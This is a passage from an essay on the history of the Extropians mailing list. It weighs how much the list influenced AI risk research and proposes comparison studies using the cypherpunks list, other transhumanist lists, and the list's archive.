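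Many of the practical methods in AI risk research come from machine learning. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that they could train a system by asking people which of two short clips of its behavior they preferred. Companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots. None of these researchers has any known posts to the list, though Christiano had earlier worked with Yudkowsky at a MIRI workshop.

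Even without the list, Good, Vinge, Drexler and Russell would have raised the main questions about AI risk. It is less clear that anyone would have founded a charity devoted to those questions in 2000, when few academics took the subject seriously. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins might have met some other way, as Bostrom and David Pearce did before they founded the World Transhumanist Association.

### Two thousand posters

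*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers roughly 2,000 authors, and even a generous count of notable members would include only a few dozen of them.

Bell was thinking of such forgotten subscribers in 1999 when he warned the list against "ancestor worship." But he gave the institute some credit for making its members' radical work more acceptable to the public. The four tests above don't measure that kind of influence.

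Bostrom, Finney and Yudkowsky were all on the list, but most of its 2,000 posters argued about subjects like gun laws and genetically modified rice and then moved on to other things. Looking only at those three could therefore exaggerate the list's influence. The list also attracted people who already cared about its subjects. Yudkowsky's first known message advertised an essay on the singularity that he had already written, so he can't have got the idea from the list, though he may have found an audience and collaborators there.

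A fair test would compare the list with others. The cypherpunks list is an obvious choice because it covered much of the same period and included some of the same people. Suppose that 30 of 2,000 Extropians posters later worked on AI risk, and only five of 2,000 cypherpunks did. The difference might only mean that people already interested in AI had chosen the Extropians list.

Other transhumanist lists from the 1990s would make a better comparison, because they attracted people with similar interests. If they produced about as many AI risk researchers for their size, those shared interests would explain more than anything special about the Extropians. Researchers would have to separate out people who posted to several lists, and leave out SL4 and Dai's everything-list because Extropians posters started both.

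Researchers could also start with the field instead of the list. Torres mentions a 2023 survey that ranked the 25 most prolific writers on existential risk, with Torres in sixth place. These writers were not chosen for their connection to the Extropians, so the share of them who had posted to the list would be a less biased measure than a roster of notable members. That share would still show only how many people took part in both the list and the field, so the next step would be to find out what each of them got from the list.

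The archive could help show how much the list influenced AI risk research. The creator of the interactive version has grouped the older messages by subject and added those from extropy-chat, where many of the regulars carried on, according to a poster who lived through the change. A researcher could therefore follow individuals for years and see whether they began writing about the dangers of AI before or after they joined those discussions. If most were already interested in the subject when they arrived, the list mainly brought like-minded people together. If many took it up after arguing with Bostrom, Hanson or Yudkowsky, the list also changed what they worked on. The missing messages from before July 1996 would make early posters such as Finney hard to judge, but Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Dai have no known posts from before then. No one is known to have published such a study.
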